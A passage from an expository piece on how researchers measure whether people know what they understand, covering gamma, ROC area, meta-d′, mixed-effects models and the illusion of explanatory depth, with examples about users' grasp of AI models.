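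The limits of the scale add to the pattern, because someone who gets every prediction wrong can't have underestimated their score and someone who gets them all right can't have overestimated it. The subtraction also contributes. If ratings and scores vary equally but are unrelated, bias will correlate with the score at about −0.71, because bias is the rating minus the score.

To remove the regression, a researcher can split the test in two, sort people by their results on one half, and compute their bias on the other. In the example, the unlucky 145 would get about half of the new items right, so their bias would be close to zero. If the weakest people on the first half still overestimate more on the second, luck on the first half can't be the cause. A longer test also helps because luck affects its scores less.

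Koch reports two other experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 people. Among those who had a language model's help with logic problems, the usual relation between low scores and high overestimation was flat or absent. That fits Koch's idea that people judge themselves by the work AI helps them produce. But the help could also have changed the relation by altering how much people's scores varied or how much they depended on luck. Splitting the test both with and without AI help would show how much of the change comes from luck.

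## Can people tell which cases they understand and which they do not?

User B's bias score is zero, but B was least sure of a correct prediction and most sure of two wrong ones. If a bank asked B to pick the three most doubtful predictions for a colleague to check, at least two would be correct. B has poor relative accuracy, which psychologists also call resolution. The usual measure of this is gamma, which the statisticians Leo Goodman and William Kruskal introduced in 1954.

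### Counting pairs

To compute gamma, a researcher pairs each prediction that a person got right with each one that the same person got wrong. A pair is concordant if the person was more confident about the right prediction and discordant if they were more confident about the wrong one. If they were equally confident about both, the pair is tied. With C concordant and D discordant pairs:

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

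User A got three predictions right and five wrong, which makes 15 pairs.

| | Wrong, 80% sure | Wrong, 70% sure | Wrong, 60% sure | Wrong, 60% sure | Wrong, 50% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% sure | Concordant | Concordant | Concordant | Concordant | Concordant |
| Right, 80% sure | Tied | Concordant | Concordant | Concordant | Concordant |
| Right, 70% sure | Discordant | Tied | Concordant | Concordant | Concordant |

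User A has 12 concordant pairs, one discordant pair and two ties, which gives a gamma of 11/13, or 0.85. User B has one concordant pair, 11 discordant pairs and three ties, which gives −10/12, or −0.83. So B, who has no bias, has much worse relative accuracy than A, who is overconfident by 32.5 points. Subtracting 32.5 points from each of A's ratings would remove the bias but leave gamma unchanged, because the ratings would stay in the same order.

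Gamma is also the proportion of untied pairs in the right order minus the proportion in the wrong order. Of A's 13 untied pairs, 92% are in the right order and 8% in the wrong order, so A's gamma is about 0.85. A gamma of zero means that a person is as likely to be more confident about the wrong prediction in a pair as about the right one.

With so few predictions, one answer can change gamma a great deal. If A had also been right about applicant 8, at 50% confidence, there would be nine concordant pairs and five discordant ones, and gamma would fall to 0.29. Luck can also produce high values. Suppose someone gets three of eight predictions right and gives a different confidence each time, but their confidence is unrelated to whether they are right. They have a one in eight chance of a gamma of 0.6 or more, and the same chance of −0.6 or less.

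Gamma is undefined for anyone who gets everything right or everything wrong, because there are no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. A researcher has to leave these people out, and they may be the ones who understand the model best. Someone who predicts 90% of a model's decisions correctly will get a perfect score on 43% of eight-item tests. Gamma is also undefined for someone like Anna, who reported 60% confidence every time, because all her pairs are tied on confidence.

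### Why psychologists chose gamma

Gamma became the standard measure largely because of Nelson's 1984 paper, *A comparison of current measures of the accuracy of feeling-of-knowing predictions*. A feeling of knowing is a person's sense that they know something they can't currently recall. Nelson discussed eight measures, three of them at length: gamma, the phi correlation and a difference score that the psychologist J. T. Hart had used. According to *Measuring Memory and Metamemory* (2008), he concluded that gamma "seems best", and most later studies of people's judgements of their own learning have used it.

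Hart's difference score is a person's average confidence when right minus their average confidence when wrong. It is 16 points for user A and −12 for user B. Fernandes and colleagues reported a difference of the same kind. But the score also depends on how widely people spread their ratings. If A had moved every rating halfway towards 70%, the score would have dropped from 16 to 8, while gamma would still be 0.85 because A would have ranked the predictions in the same order.

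*New improved gamma* (Higham and Higham, 2018) lists Nelson's reasons for preferring gamma. Gamma requires only that the ratings have an order, so "confident" doesn't have to be a fixed distance from "very confident". It can reach +1 in most circumstances, and it works with any number of confidence levels. The phi correlation, an ordinary correlation between confidence and being right or wrong, can't reach +1 if a person uses more than two levels of confidence, even if every right answer is rated above every wrong one.

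These advantages matter for studies of AI models, which often collect ratings on five-point or seven-point scales. Gamma can use those ratings directly, whereas a bias score requires converting them to percentages.

### Ties and the rating scale

The main technical criticism of gamma is that it ignores tied pairs. Suppose a person rates their confidence at 60% for 19 of 20 predictions and 70% for the other. Half of the 20 are right, including the one at 70%. This gives 10 concordant pairs, no discordant pairs and 90 ties, so gamma is a perfect 1, even though the person has only shown that they could tell one prediction from the rest.

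Whether to ignore ties depends on what causes them. Gonzalez and Nelson, in *Measuring ordinal association in situations that contain tied scores*, argue that researchers should leave ties out when the procedure forces people to produce them. Anyone who rates 20 predictions on a seven-point scale has to repeat some ratings, so a tie may hide a difference that the person felt. Someone who gives two predictions the same rating on a scale from 0 to 100 may feel no difference between them, and in that case leaving out the tie makes the person look more discerning than they are.

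Higham and Higham show how much the scale matters with a made-up student who rates how likely she is to recall each of 50 word pairs, then recalls 30 of them. They sort the same ratings into ten, five or two levels. Matching each recalled item with each forgotten one always gives 600 pairs. The last column is calculated from their counts and treats ties as pairs that the student could not tell apart.

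| Levels of confidence | Concordant | Discordant | Tied | Gamma | (C − D) / all 600 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 554 | 28 | 18 | 0.904 | 0.877 |
| 5 | 540 | 24 | 36 | 0.915 | 0.860 |
| 2 | 425 | 15 | 160 | 0.932 | 0.683 |

Gamma rises as the confidence scale gets coarser, even though the student's judgement stays the same. Counting ties lowers the result instead. With ten levels, the results with and without ties nearly agree, which is a good reason to collect confidence on a fine scale.

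Gamma can also change with response bias, a tendency to use the high or low end of the scale. Masson and Rotello (2009) examined the claim that gamma measures accuracy without assumptions about how confidence is distributed, and Higham and Higham credit them with showing that response bias distorts it. For example, if User A could answer only "sure" or "unsure" and used "sure" for confidence of 70% or more, gamma would be 1. If A used "sure" only for 80% or more, gamma would be 0.78, even though A's underlying confidence would be the same.

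Benjamin and Diaz raised a different objection in 2008, which Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues (2014), in *Type-1 error inflation in the traditional by-participant analysis to metamemory accuracy*, describe. Gamma cannot go above 1, so equal steps along its scale don't mean the same thing. At a gamma of 0.50, a person has three concordant pairs for every discordant one, and at 0.51 the ratio has hardly changed. At 0.98 the ratio is 99 to 1, and at 0.99 it is 199 to 1. Averaging gammas or subtracting one from another treats these steps as equal. Benjamin and Diaz proposed a transformed version:

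G* = log((1 + gamma) / (1 − gamma))

This is the logarithm of C/D, and it has no upper or lower limit. But it is infinite when a person has no discordant pairs, which often happens on short tests.

### The area under the curve

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a measure from signal detection theory, uses every pair of one right and one wrong prediction. To draw the curve, a researcher takes each confidence level in turn and finds the share of a person's right predictions, and the share of their wrong ones, that they rated at that level or higher. User A rated two of three right predictions and one of five wrong ones at 80% or higher, and all three right ones and two of the five wrong ones at 70% or higher. The researcher plots the two shares for each level as a point and joins the points with straight lines. If confidence were unrelated to success, the points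 would lie near the diagonal and the area under the curve would be about 0.5.

The area can be found without a graph, because it is the proportion of pairs in the right order, with each tie counting as half:

area = (C + ties / 2) / all pairs of a right and a wrong prediction

User A's area is 13/15, or 0.87, and user B's is 2.5/15, or 0.17. The person who rated 19 of 20 predictions the same had a gamma of 1 but has an area of 0.55. Higham and Higham show that without ties, gamma equals 2 × area − 1, and they therefore recommend estimating gamma from the area.

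They tested this recommendation in 36 simulated experiments, each with 100,000 simulated people who rated 100 items. Gamma computed from pairs was nearly always too high, and gamma computed from the area tended to be too low. The value from the area was closer to the truth in 31 of the 36 experiments. The exceptions occurred when simulated people used mainly high ratings, which leaves few points where the curve bends most. All the simulations assumed that confidence follows bell curves, so the result might differ for real ratings that bunch at 50% and 100%.

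The straight-line version of the area doesn't depend on bell curves. Other measures from signal detection theory fit a smooth curve to the points and assume that a person's right and wrong answers come from two separate bell-shaped distributions of felt evidence. Murayama and colleagues doubt this assumption for studies in which people rate everything they have studied, because all the items probably belong to one distribution. The same doubt applies to a set of loan applicants, because nobody can divide them into rightly and wrongly predicted until after the test.

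None of these measures solves the problem of short tests. The table compares them on the original data and on the version in which A also got applicant 8 right.

| Measure | User A | User B | User A with applicant 8 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.85 | −0.83 | 0.29 |
| Gamma from the area | 0.73 | −0.67 | 0.25 |
| G* (natural logarithm) | 2.48 | −2.40 | 0.59 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
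| Hart's difference score (points) | 16 | −12 | 5 |

One more correct answer cuts every version of A's result sharply, so choosing another formula helps much less than adding items.

### Easier tests give higher scores

According to Vuorre and Metcalfe, Nelson also recommended gamma because he thought it was theoretically independent of how well people do on the task. If so, two people who are equally good at telling which of their own answers are right would get the same gamma, even if one took an easy test and the other a hard one.

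Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested this on large existing datasets in which people made two-choice decisions and rated their confidence. Gamma, the area under the curve and Hart's difference score all rose strongly as the task got easier. Gamma rose by an average of about three standard deviations between the hardest and easiest conditions, a very large effect by the standards of psychology.

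This makes explanation displays harder to compare. Cheng and colleagues' interactive displays raised test scores. If they had also raised gamma, it might have been because they taught people which answers to doubt, or only because they made the questions easier.

Meta-d′ is the best-known attempt to separate the two. It starts from d′, which measures how well a person makes the decisions themselves. For a loan model that approves or rejects applicants, a user's d′ depends on how often they predict "approve" for the applicants it approves (H) and for those it rejects (F):

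d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A user who predicts "approve" for 84% of the approved applicants and 16% of the rejected ones has a d′ of about 2. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* defines a person's meta-d′ as the d′ that an observer with the same response bias and perfect insight would need to produce that person's confidence ratings. If the user's meta-d′ is 1, their confidence is only as informative as that of such an observer with a d′ of 1. The ratio meta-d′/d′, or M-ratio, is then 0.5. An M-ratio of 1 would mean that their confidence reflects all the information they used to make the predictions.

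In Rahnev's data, meta-d′ and gamma both rose as tasks got easier, but the M-ratio fell only slightly. Dividing a person's gamma by the gamma that signal detection theory predicts for their d′ worked about as well as the M-ratio. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ worked less well, so *Measuring metacognitive performance* advises against it.

Such ratios need many more items than most studies of AI models use. Rahnev computed each of 17 measures twice per person, once from odd-numbered and once from even-numbered trials, and correlated the results. The average correlation was 0.42 with 50 trials and 0.86 with 100. He recommends at least 100 trials per person for comparing individuals. The ratios were also unstable from day to day. Even with 400 trials, the M-ratio's reliability between days was only 0.42, compared with 0.75 for Hart's difference score.

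Meta-d′ also requires a choice between two options, so a researcher can't compute it for users A and B, who chose among five ranges of risk. To get an M-ratio for users of a loan model, a researcher would have to ask each user for about a hundred approve-or-reject predictions. That is feasible in a paid session, but users would probably keep learning about the model as they answered, so later predictions would measure a different level of understanding than earlier ones.

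### When everyone answers the same items

The criticism with the most serious consequences is about how researchers analyze gammas. They usually compute one gamma per person, then test whether the average differs from zero. Murayama and colleagues show that this can produce many false positives, whichever measure of relative accuracy a researcher uses.

Suppose most people feel less sure about self-employed applicants, and a test happens to include two for whom the model's decisions are hard to predict. Everyone who takes the test will tend to get a positive gamma, though a larger sample of applicants might show no relation between confidence and success. Testing a thousand people would make the result look more certain without correcting the error, because they would all be tested on the same applicants.

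Murayama and colleagues simulated experiments with 20 to 80 people and 10 to 70 items, in which confidence had no true relation to success. A sound test should falsely detect a relation about 5% of the time. When some items were harder than others and people's ratings of the same item were somewhat alike, the usual analysis did so more than 30% of the time in the worst cases. False detections became more common with more people and less common with more items. Experiments on explanation displays often test many people on few items. In Chromik and colleagues' experiment, for example, 107 people each made eight predictions.

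Their remedy is a mixed-effects model, which analyses every answer from every person at once. If p is the probability that a person gets an item right, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + item's easiness + person's ability + (b + person's own slope) × confidence

The key number is b, which measures how much the odds of being right rise with confidence. If the odds grow by half for every ten points of confidence, someone with even odds at 50% confidence has odds of 3 to 2 at 60% confidence, or a 60% chance of being right. In the simulations, this model kept false positives near 5% with as few as ten items per person and found real relations about as often as the usual method. It assumes that the log odds rise linearly with confidence, but it still performed well when simulated people used the rating scale in different ways.

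Adding items does not always reduce false positives in the usual analysis. When Murayama and colleagues compared two conditions that used different items, false positives stayed high however many items they added. The same problem would arise in comparing people's gamma on the cases a model gets right with their gamma on the cases it gets wrong, since these are necessarily different cases. Comparing two displays on the same applicants should be safer, because any quirk in the choice of applicants affects both groups.

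### How well readers do

Research on reading gives the best idea of what to expect. Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, combined 94 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.26) between people's judgements of how well they understood each text and their test results. If that were a gamma correlation, people would put about 62 of every 100 untied pairs of texts in the right order, compared with 50 by guessing. *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), another meta-analysis, describes learners as "strikingly poor" at monitoring their comprehension.

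Vuorre and Metcalfe note that comprehension is an unusually hard case, and that in most tasks people can tell what they know. The low average correlation for reading may also be partly due to the tests. If a researcher measures how well someone understood a text with only one or two questions, luck will weaken the correlation even for readers who are very good at judging their own understanding.

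Accuracy also varies widely around this average, depending on the conditions. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* cites gammas of zero or lower for children and 0.27 for adults. When people wrote down keywords for each text some time after reading it and before rating it, gamma rose to about 0.40 for sixth-graders and 0.70 for adults. This fits Glenberg and Epstein's idea that people judge better when they have some experience of using what they know, since trying to recall a text's main points after a delay shows people what they remember. Prinz and colleagues also found that the timing of the judgement and the format of the test questions affected accuracy.

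### What takes the place of a text?

The items people rate in a reading study are texts, but a researcher studying an AI model has to decide what the items will be, and that choice affects what gamma means.

One option is to make each prediction an item, as with users A and B. This is easy, since every prediction test already produces right and wrong answers. But people's confidence may reflect how clear the case is rather than what they know about the model. Suppose Clara always predicts that a model will label film reviews correctly, and she is 90% sure about clear reviews and 60% sure about ambiguous ones. If the model labels nine of ten clear reviews and seven of ten ambiguous ones correctly, Clara has 27 concordant pairs and 7 discordant ones. Her gamma is 0.59, though she knows nothing specific about the model. If the researcher chose reviews so that clear ones made up the same share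 of the model's successes as of its mistakes, her gamma would be zero.

When people give the rating also matters, because answering can itself improve their judgement. To find out whether people know in advance which of a model's decisions they could predict, researchers have to ask for the rating before people try to predict them.

People can also take their confidence from what an AI displays. Cau and Spano describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence moved towards the confidence that an AI displayed, and stayed there after the AI was gone. If a loan model displays 95% confidence in some decisions and 55% in others, people may copy those figures. If the model is more confident in the decisions that are easier to predict, copying would raise people's gamma without changing what they understand.

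Researchers could also treat each feature as an item, which is closer to a reading study. For example, a loan officer could rate how well they understand what a model does with each of five features, then answer four counterfactual questions about each one.

| Feature | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Correct answers out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 6 | 4 |
| Income | 6 | 1 |
| Existing debt | 5 | 3 |
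| Dependants | 3 | 2 |
| Postcode | 2 | 0 |

Scores out of four can be ranked, so any two features can form a pair. Seven of the ten pairs are concordant, two are discordant and one is tied, so gamma is 0.56. Without income, the officer's gamma would be 1. The officer judges their understanding well except for income, and a single rating of "the model" would not have shown this. For scores with several values, some researchers prefer an ordinary correlation. *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts* used one because both judgements and test scores ran from 0 to 5, and describes gamma as more suitable for answers that are simply right or wrong.

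The number of features limits how precise this measure can be. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm had 15 attributes, which make 105 pairs, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' smaller model had two features, which make only one. Rating each feature separately also can't show whether people understand how features work together.

The item can also be a type of input, such as applicants who are self-employed, under 25 or new to the country. People rate how well they could predict the model's decisions for each type and then make several predictions of each. This comes closest to what a user needs to know. A loan officer, for example, has to decide which applications to look at more closely before knowing how the model will treat them. But eight types with ten predictions each take 80 predictions and produce only 28 pairs, and unusual cases like the apartment with three bathrooms are rare in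 real data.

How much the test items vary can matter more than what kind they are. Glenberg and Epstein's students could tell which subjects they understood better, but not which texts within a subject. Similarly, someone who uses one AI model for both loans and film reviews might know that they predict it better on loans, but not know which loans they predict well. A test that mixed the two would give a high gamma, and a test on loans alone might give zero. Researchers should therefore choose items that differ in the same ways as the cases users have to tell apart in their work.

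### Few results for AI models

Few studies seem to have measured whether people know which parts of a model's behaviour they understand, though several come close. Hase and Bansal checked whether students' higher ratings of explanations were associated with correct counterfactual predictions, but the students did not rate how sure they were of those predictions.

Xuan and colleagues compared people who misread an explanation with other people who recognised its limits, whereas gamma compares one person's answers with one another. Still, those who misread it were more confident, which suggests that people can be most confident where an explanation has misled them. If so, they would get a negative gamma on statements of that kind.

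Fernandes and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their own answers, as did Cau and Spano. People can know which of their answers are probably wrong without knowing when the AI's answer will differ from theirs. Judging whether a language model's answer is correct is a third skill, because a user can recognize a wrong answer that they would not have predicted.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes work that already adapts meta-d′ and similar statistical measures to test whether a large language model is more confident when it is right. Chromik and colleagues' confidence ratings would be suitable data for applying these measures to users. Each person's eight predictions are too few to analyze alone, but a mixed-effects model could use all 107 people's answers together.

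A new experiment could give each person a different random selection from several hundred applicants, so that one unusual selection would not affect everyone. If each person made 20 predictions on a scale from 0 to 100, a few hundred people would be enough for a usable estimate for the group. Half of the people could give their ratings before making the predictions and the other half afterward, which would also show how much of people's insight comes from trying to answer.

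## Does a lower rating after an attempted explanation reveal an illusion?

Unlike bias scores and gamma, re-rating does not need a test with checkable answers. A researcher asks people to rate how well they understand something, has them try to explain it, and asks again. If the second rating is lower, researchers usually conclude that people first overrated themselves and then noticed their mistake. That conclusion depends on the second rating being accurate, but the method provides no way to check that.

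### The procedure

Rozenblit and Keil's experiments had more stages than most later ones. People rated their understanding of an item again after writing an explanation of it, after answering a question about its mechanism, and after reading an expert's account.

These later ratings measure different things. Wilson points out in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that people get no outside information while writing their own explanation, so a lower rating at that point must come from trying to explain. Reading the expert's explanation shows people what they were missing but also teaches it to them, so their rating could fall or rise. Most later researchers keep only the first rating and the one that follows the written explanation.

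Across Rozenblit and Keil's twelve studies, ratings fell for devices and natural phenomena, but hardly at all for procedures. Keil (2003) wrote that people were "greatly surprised later at their own ignorance". Mills and Keil (2004) studied 48 children in each of three school years and found that second-graders and fourth-graders also lowered their ratings for devices after trying to explain them.

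Rozenblit and Keil also warned some people in advance that their knowledge would be tested. They report that the warning made the drop smaller but did not remove it, in a passage quoted in the Skeptophilia blog post *The illusion of understanding* (2015). Careless first ratings therefore explain at most part of the drop.

The size of the drop varies a good deal between items. In *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, Wilson and Marsh had about 50 people explain five devices, and ratings fell significantly for four of them. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, which divides the average drop by a measure of how much people vary) were 0.37 for a can opener, 0.65 for piano keys, 0.67 for a zipper and 0.83 for a car's ignition system. An estimate of the illusion's size based on a handful of items therefore depends partly on which items the researchers chose.

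### Why the drop does not measure the gap

Suppose a loan officer rates her understanding of a model at 6 out of 7, tries to explain how it reaches its decisions, and then rates herself at 4. Call the first rating R1, the second R2, and her true understanding, if anyone could place it on the same scale, U. Her overestimate was R1 − U before the attempt and R2 − U after it. The drop is the difference between the two:

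drop = (R1 − U) − (R2 − U) = R1 − R2

U cancels out. The drop is therefore the same however much or little she understands:

| True understanding | Overestimate before (R1 = 6) | Overestimate after (R2 = 4) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Only in the second row does the drop equal her original overestimate. In the first row it shows half of it. In the last row she was right to begin with, and failing to put her knowledge into words made her underrate herself. Rearranging the formula shows what the method assumes:

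original overestimate = drop + (R2 − U)

The drop measures the gap only if R2 equals U, that is, if people rate themselves accurately after trying to explain.

The formula also assumes that U stays the same, but trying to explain something can teach people about it. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton et al., 2023) cites research in which explaining a topic improved learning more than reading the material twice. If the loan officer's true understanding rose from 3 to 4 while she was writing, her overestimate fell from 3 to 0, although her rating fell by only 2 points.

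### Other reasons why a rating might fall

A drop in ratings also has to be caused by the attempt to explain, or it isn't evidence that explaining revealed anything. Meyers and colleagues list several other possible causes.

People often rate themselves higher the first time researchers ask than they do later, even if nothing happens in between. Psychologists call this initial elevation bias. People may also take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high, since in ordinary conversation someone who repeats a question usually has a reason. Being asked again also gives them more time to think, which may lead to a more modest answer whether or not they write anything down.

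People may also read the question differently the second time. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker. That person wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Someone who rates their understanding of a zipper at 6 may mean that they can use one and know what it does. After a researcher asks them for a chain of causes, they may realise that the question was about the mechanism and choose 3, so both ratings could be accurate answers to different questions.

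Participants may guess what result the researcher hopes for and give it, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has just struggled to write an explanation can easily guess that the researcher expects a lower rating.

Regression to the mean is less of a threat here than to bias scores. Chance errors push some first ratings up and others down, so they cannot lower the average for a whole group, but they can lower it if a researcher looks only at the people or items with the highest first ratings.

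Ratings for procedures like cooking pasta fall less than ratings for devices like zippers. This counts against some of these causes, including the possibility that being asked twice always lowers ratings by the same amount. But the comparison does not rule out a shift in how people read the scale for devices, because the question "How well do you know how to cook pasta?" means the same thing before and after someone describes the steps.

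### Ratings that fall for things people did not explain

Meyers and colleagues tested several of these possibilities in three preregistered experiments with Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and Canada.

In the first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices: a zipper, a speedometer, a piano key, a helicopter, a sewing machine and a quartz watch. Each person tried to explain one of them and then rated all six again. If explaining a device exposes gaps in what people know about that device, only its rating should fall. On average, ratings for the other five fell at least as much as the rating for the explained device.

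The second experiment, with 327 people and the same devices, added a control group that typed out a paragraph describing a bedroom instead of explaining anything. Before both sets of ratings, the researchers also told everyone that "understanding" meant being able to state how each step causes the next from start to finish. The third experiment, with 264 people, kept this design but replaced four of the devices with how snow forms, how earthquakes occur, how trade with China affects the average American and how legal immigration affects the American job market.

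| Experiment | Drop for the thing explained | Drop for things not explained | Drop in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.54 | No control group |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People who explained nothing also lowered their ratings. Their drop was about half as large as the drop for the explained device in the second experiment, and about 70% as large in the third. Subtracting their drop leaves the effect of explaining something on its own rating, which was 0.17 of a point on a seven-point scale in the second experiment and 0.06 in the third.

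Even the 0.17 is uncertain. Meyers and colleagues report p = .046 from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The more common two-tailed test would give about .09. In their third experiment, they also report a steeper drop among people who explained something, but the averages show that the difference came almost entirely from the things those people had not explained. The effects on unexplained things, 0.25 and 0.27 of a point beyond the control group, are better supported.

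More people also dropped out of the explanation group than the control group. In the second experiment, 172 people finished in the control group and 156 in the explanation group. In the third, 145 and 119 finished, respectively. People who gave up rather than write an explanation may have differed from those who stayed, for instance in how ready they were to question themselves. Meyers and colleagues reply that if dropout had caused the effects, they should have been larger in the third experiment, where dropout was more uneven, but they were smaller. This is only partly reassuring, because the two experiments also used different items.

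To deal with shifts in meaning, Meyers and colleagues defined "understanding" in advance, and the drop for the explained device was nearly the same as before (0.36 and 0.39). But the definition seems to have lowered the first ratings. For the same six devices, the average first rating was 3.99 in the first experiment and about 3.5 in the second. The groups were recruited separately, so this comparison is only suggestive. If the wording did cause the difference, two sentences in the instructions changed ratings more than trying to explain a device did.

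Meyers and colleagues doubt that demand effects explain their results, because people who thought the researchers wanted lower ratings should have lowered all of them alike. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers or how snow forms rated their understanding of that topic higher afterwards and their understanding of everything else lower. This rules out a simple rule such as "take a point off everything". But people who felt they had explained something well could still have kept that rating up and lowered the rest because they thought the researchers expected it.

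### One effect or two?

The fall in ratings of unrelated knowledge suggests that failing to explain something makes people feel less knowledgeable in general. Meyers and colleagues considered two explanations. People may have a separate illusion about each thing, and failing to explain one makes them doubt the others. Or they may only be overconfident in general, and any failure lowers that confidence. These explanations are hard to tell apart unless such failures leave confidence in some kinds of knowledge unchanged.

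Meyers's thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, extends the work to six experiments and argues that trying and failing to explain something both shows people gaps in their knowledge of it and temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

In the thesis, ratings for familiar film plots fell after an attempted explanation, contrary to earlier findings, but ratings for common procedures did not. When Meyers put common procedures on the same list as other items, no ratings fell. A measure of how well someone understands zippers should not depend on what else is on the list. People who have just rated something they really can do may use the scale more strictly from the start, but the experiment did not test this.

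An unpublished 2015 manuscript by Roeder and Nelson, however, suggests that failing to explain something is not the only reason ratings fall. As Meyers and colleagues describe it, explaining how to boil an egg, which most people know how to do, lowered people's ratings for other things about as much as explaining something harder. But the study had no group that explained nothing, so repeated rating alone could have produced the drop.

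### Transfer and persistence

Wilson found an even stronger effect on unexplained things in a laboratory study at Lehigh University. Sixty-nine psychology students rated their understanding of twelve household devices, then explained six of them, rating each one again right after explaining it. They rated the other six again at the end. The average rating across all twelve devices fell from 4.12 to 3.40, and it fell significantly more for the devices the students had not explained.

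Wilson criticizes Meyers and colleagues for having people re-rate all six things on one page, which may have encouraged them to adjust the ratings to one another. Wilson's students instead saw one device at a time, and they still lowered their ratings for the unexplained ones. But they always re-rated those last, after six attempts at explaining, whereas they re-rated the first device after only one. If each failure lowers confidence further, the order alone could have made the drop larger for unexplained devices.

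Wilson thinks a control group that explains nothing is irrelevant to the question of transfer, because the explained devices serve as the comparison. But those devices cannot show how much ratings would have fallen without any explaining. In the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, ratings fell by 0.15 to 0.19 of a point without it.

In a second experiment, 133 students returned about eight days after rating and explaining devices. Wilson asked them to rate their current understanding without trying to recall their earlier answers. Their ratings of the devices they had explained were slightly higher than at the end of the first session, but well below their original ratings. They also rated six devices that were not in the first session, such as a humidifier and a vacuum cleaner.

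| Role of the device in the first session | First rating in the second session | Rating after explaining it in the second session |
|---|---|---|
| Rated and explained | 3.13 | 2.93 |
| Rated only | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Not included | 2.91 | 2.82 |

The first ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of device, so the students rated their understanding of devices new to the study about as low as that of devices they had already tried to explain. When they then explained the new devices, their ratings fell only slightly, and not significantly. A researcher who had run only the second session would have concluded that students have no illusion of understanding devices such as humidifiers.

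The students may have learned from the first session how little they know about household devices, and then rated the new ones accurately. Or they may have become cautious and rated everything low, regardless of what they knew. The ratings alone do not show which happened, because the study did not measure U. The new devices may also have been ones that students already felt they knew less about. No group rated them without going through a first session, so the study cannot rule this out.

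Wilson argues that the lasting fall in ratings rules out regression to the mean as the cause of the illusion. It does not rule out initial elevation, in which people rate themselves too high only the first time they are asked. Their ratings would then be lower than the first ones both at the end of the session and a week later. To tell whether explaining or initial elevation caused the fall, a study would need a group that gave ratings in both sessions and never explained anything.

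### Do the second ratings match the explanations?

Researchers can estimate U, at least roughly, because the procedure produces a written explanation to go with each participant's second rating. Several have graded these explanations, mainly to find out who lowers their ratings most.

Wilson had two research assistants count the causal links in every explanation and then settle their disagreements. A link consists of one part, what it does, and the part it acts on, so "the slider pushes the teeth together" would be one link in an explanation of a zipper. The students also estimated what percentage of the possible information they had given.

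In the first experiment, both measures predicted the size of the drop. Students lowered their rating about 0.08 of a point less for each extra causal link, and about 0.36 of a point less for each extra 10 percentage points of completeness they claimed. In the second experiment, which had about twice as many students, the completeness estimates again predicted the drop. The number of links did not predict it reliably once the analysis allowed the relationship between links and the drop to vary from student to student.

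The second rating is more closely related to what people think of their explanation than to a count of what the explanation contains. This is weak support for treating the second rating as accurate. The students estimated the completeness of their own explanations after giving their second ratings of understanding, so they may have chosen percentages that were consistent with those ratings. The count is also a rough measure, because it reflects how much mechanism someone described more than whether the description was right.

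Meyers's thesis compares the drop in ratings with a more direct measure of the gap. Meyers used ChatGPT to grade the explanations and calculated how far each person's rating of an item exceeded the grade. People with a larger excess lowered their ratings more, but only for the item they had explained. This fits the two-effects account, in which people respond to specific gaps in their understanding of the item they explained and only to a general feeling about the others.

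Part of the correlation between the excess and the drop in rating may be an artefact. If Q is the graded quality of the explanation, the excess is R1 − Q and the drop is R1 − R2. Both contain the first rating, R1, so anyone whose first rating was too high by chance will tend to have a large excess and a large drop, even if they never noticed what was wrong with their explanation. Chance error in R1 would not affect the drop on other items, which have their own first ratings. A cleaner check is whether the second rating, R2, predicts Q better than R1 does.

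Even a strong correlation between the second ratings (R2) and Q would not show whether they are too high or too low, since everyone could still be overrating their understanding by a point. To find out, graders have to score the explanations on the same scale that people used for their ratings.

### Making a drop interpretable

Before treating a drop as an effect of explaining, researchers need a randomly assigned group that gives both ratings without explaining anything. As Meyers and colleagues did, they can fill the time with some other writing, so that the groups do not differ merely in how long they spent. The effect of explaining is then:

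effect = average drop with explaining − average drop without explaining

A stricter comparison replaces the filler with a task that also makes people think about the topic. Wilson describes a 2016 study by Johnson and colleagues in which people who only reflected on how well they could explain a device lowered their ratings, but by less than people who wrote an explanation. Kling, in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, quotes the abstract of a 2013 study of political policies by Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues. Asking people to explain how a policy works lowered their self-rated understanding and made their views more moderate, but having them list reasons for their view did neither. If the finding about understanding is right, writing about a policy is not enough to lower ratings.

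Crawford and Ruscio reported in 2021 that three preregistered attempts to closely replicate the 2013 experiments did not find the moderation in people's opinions. The ratings of understanding may still have fallen. But a change in opinions would have been separate evidence that people had really come to see their own knowledge differently. Without it, the only evidence is again the ratings themselves.

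To test whether the drop in ratings is specific to what people explained, researchers should also have them re-rate some things they did not explain, mixing the two in random order. They should define "understanding" in the same words before both ratings, and include both difficult items and easy procedures and compare the results.

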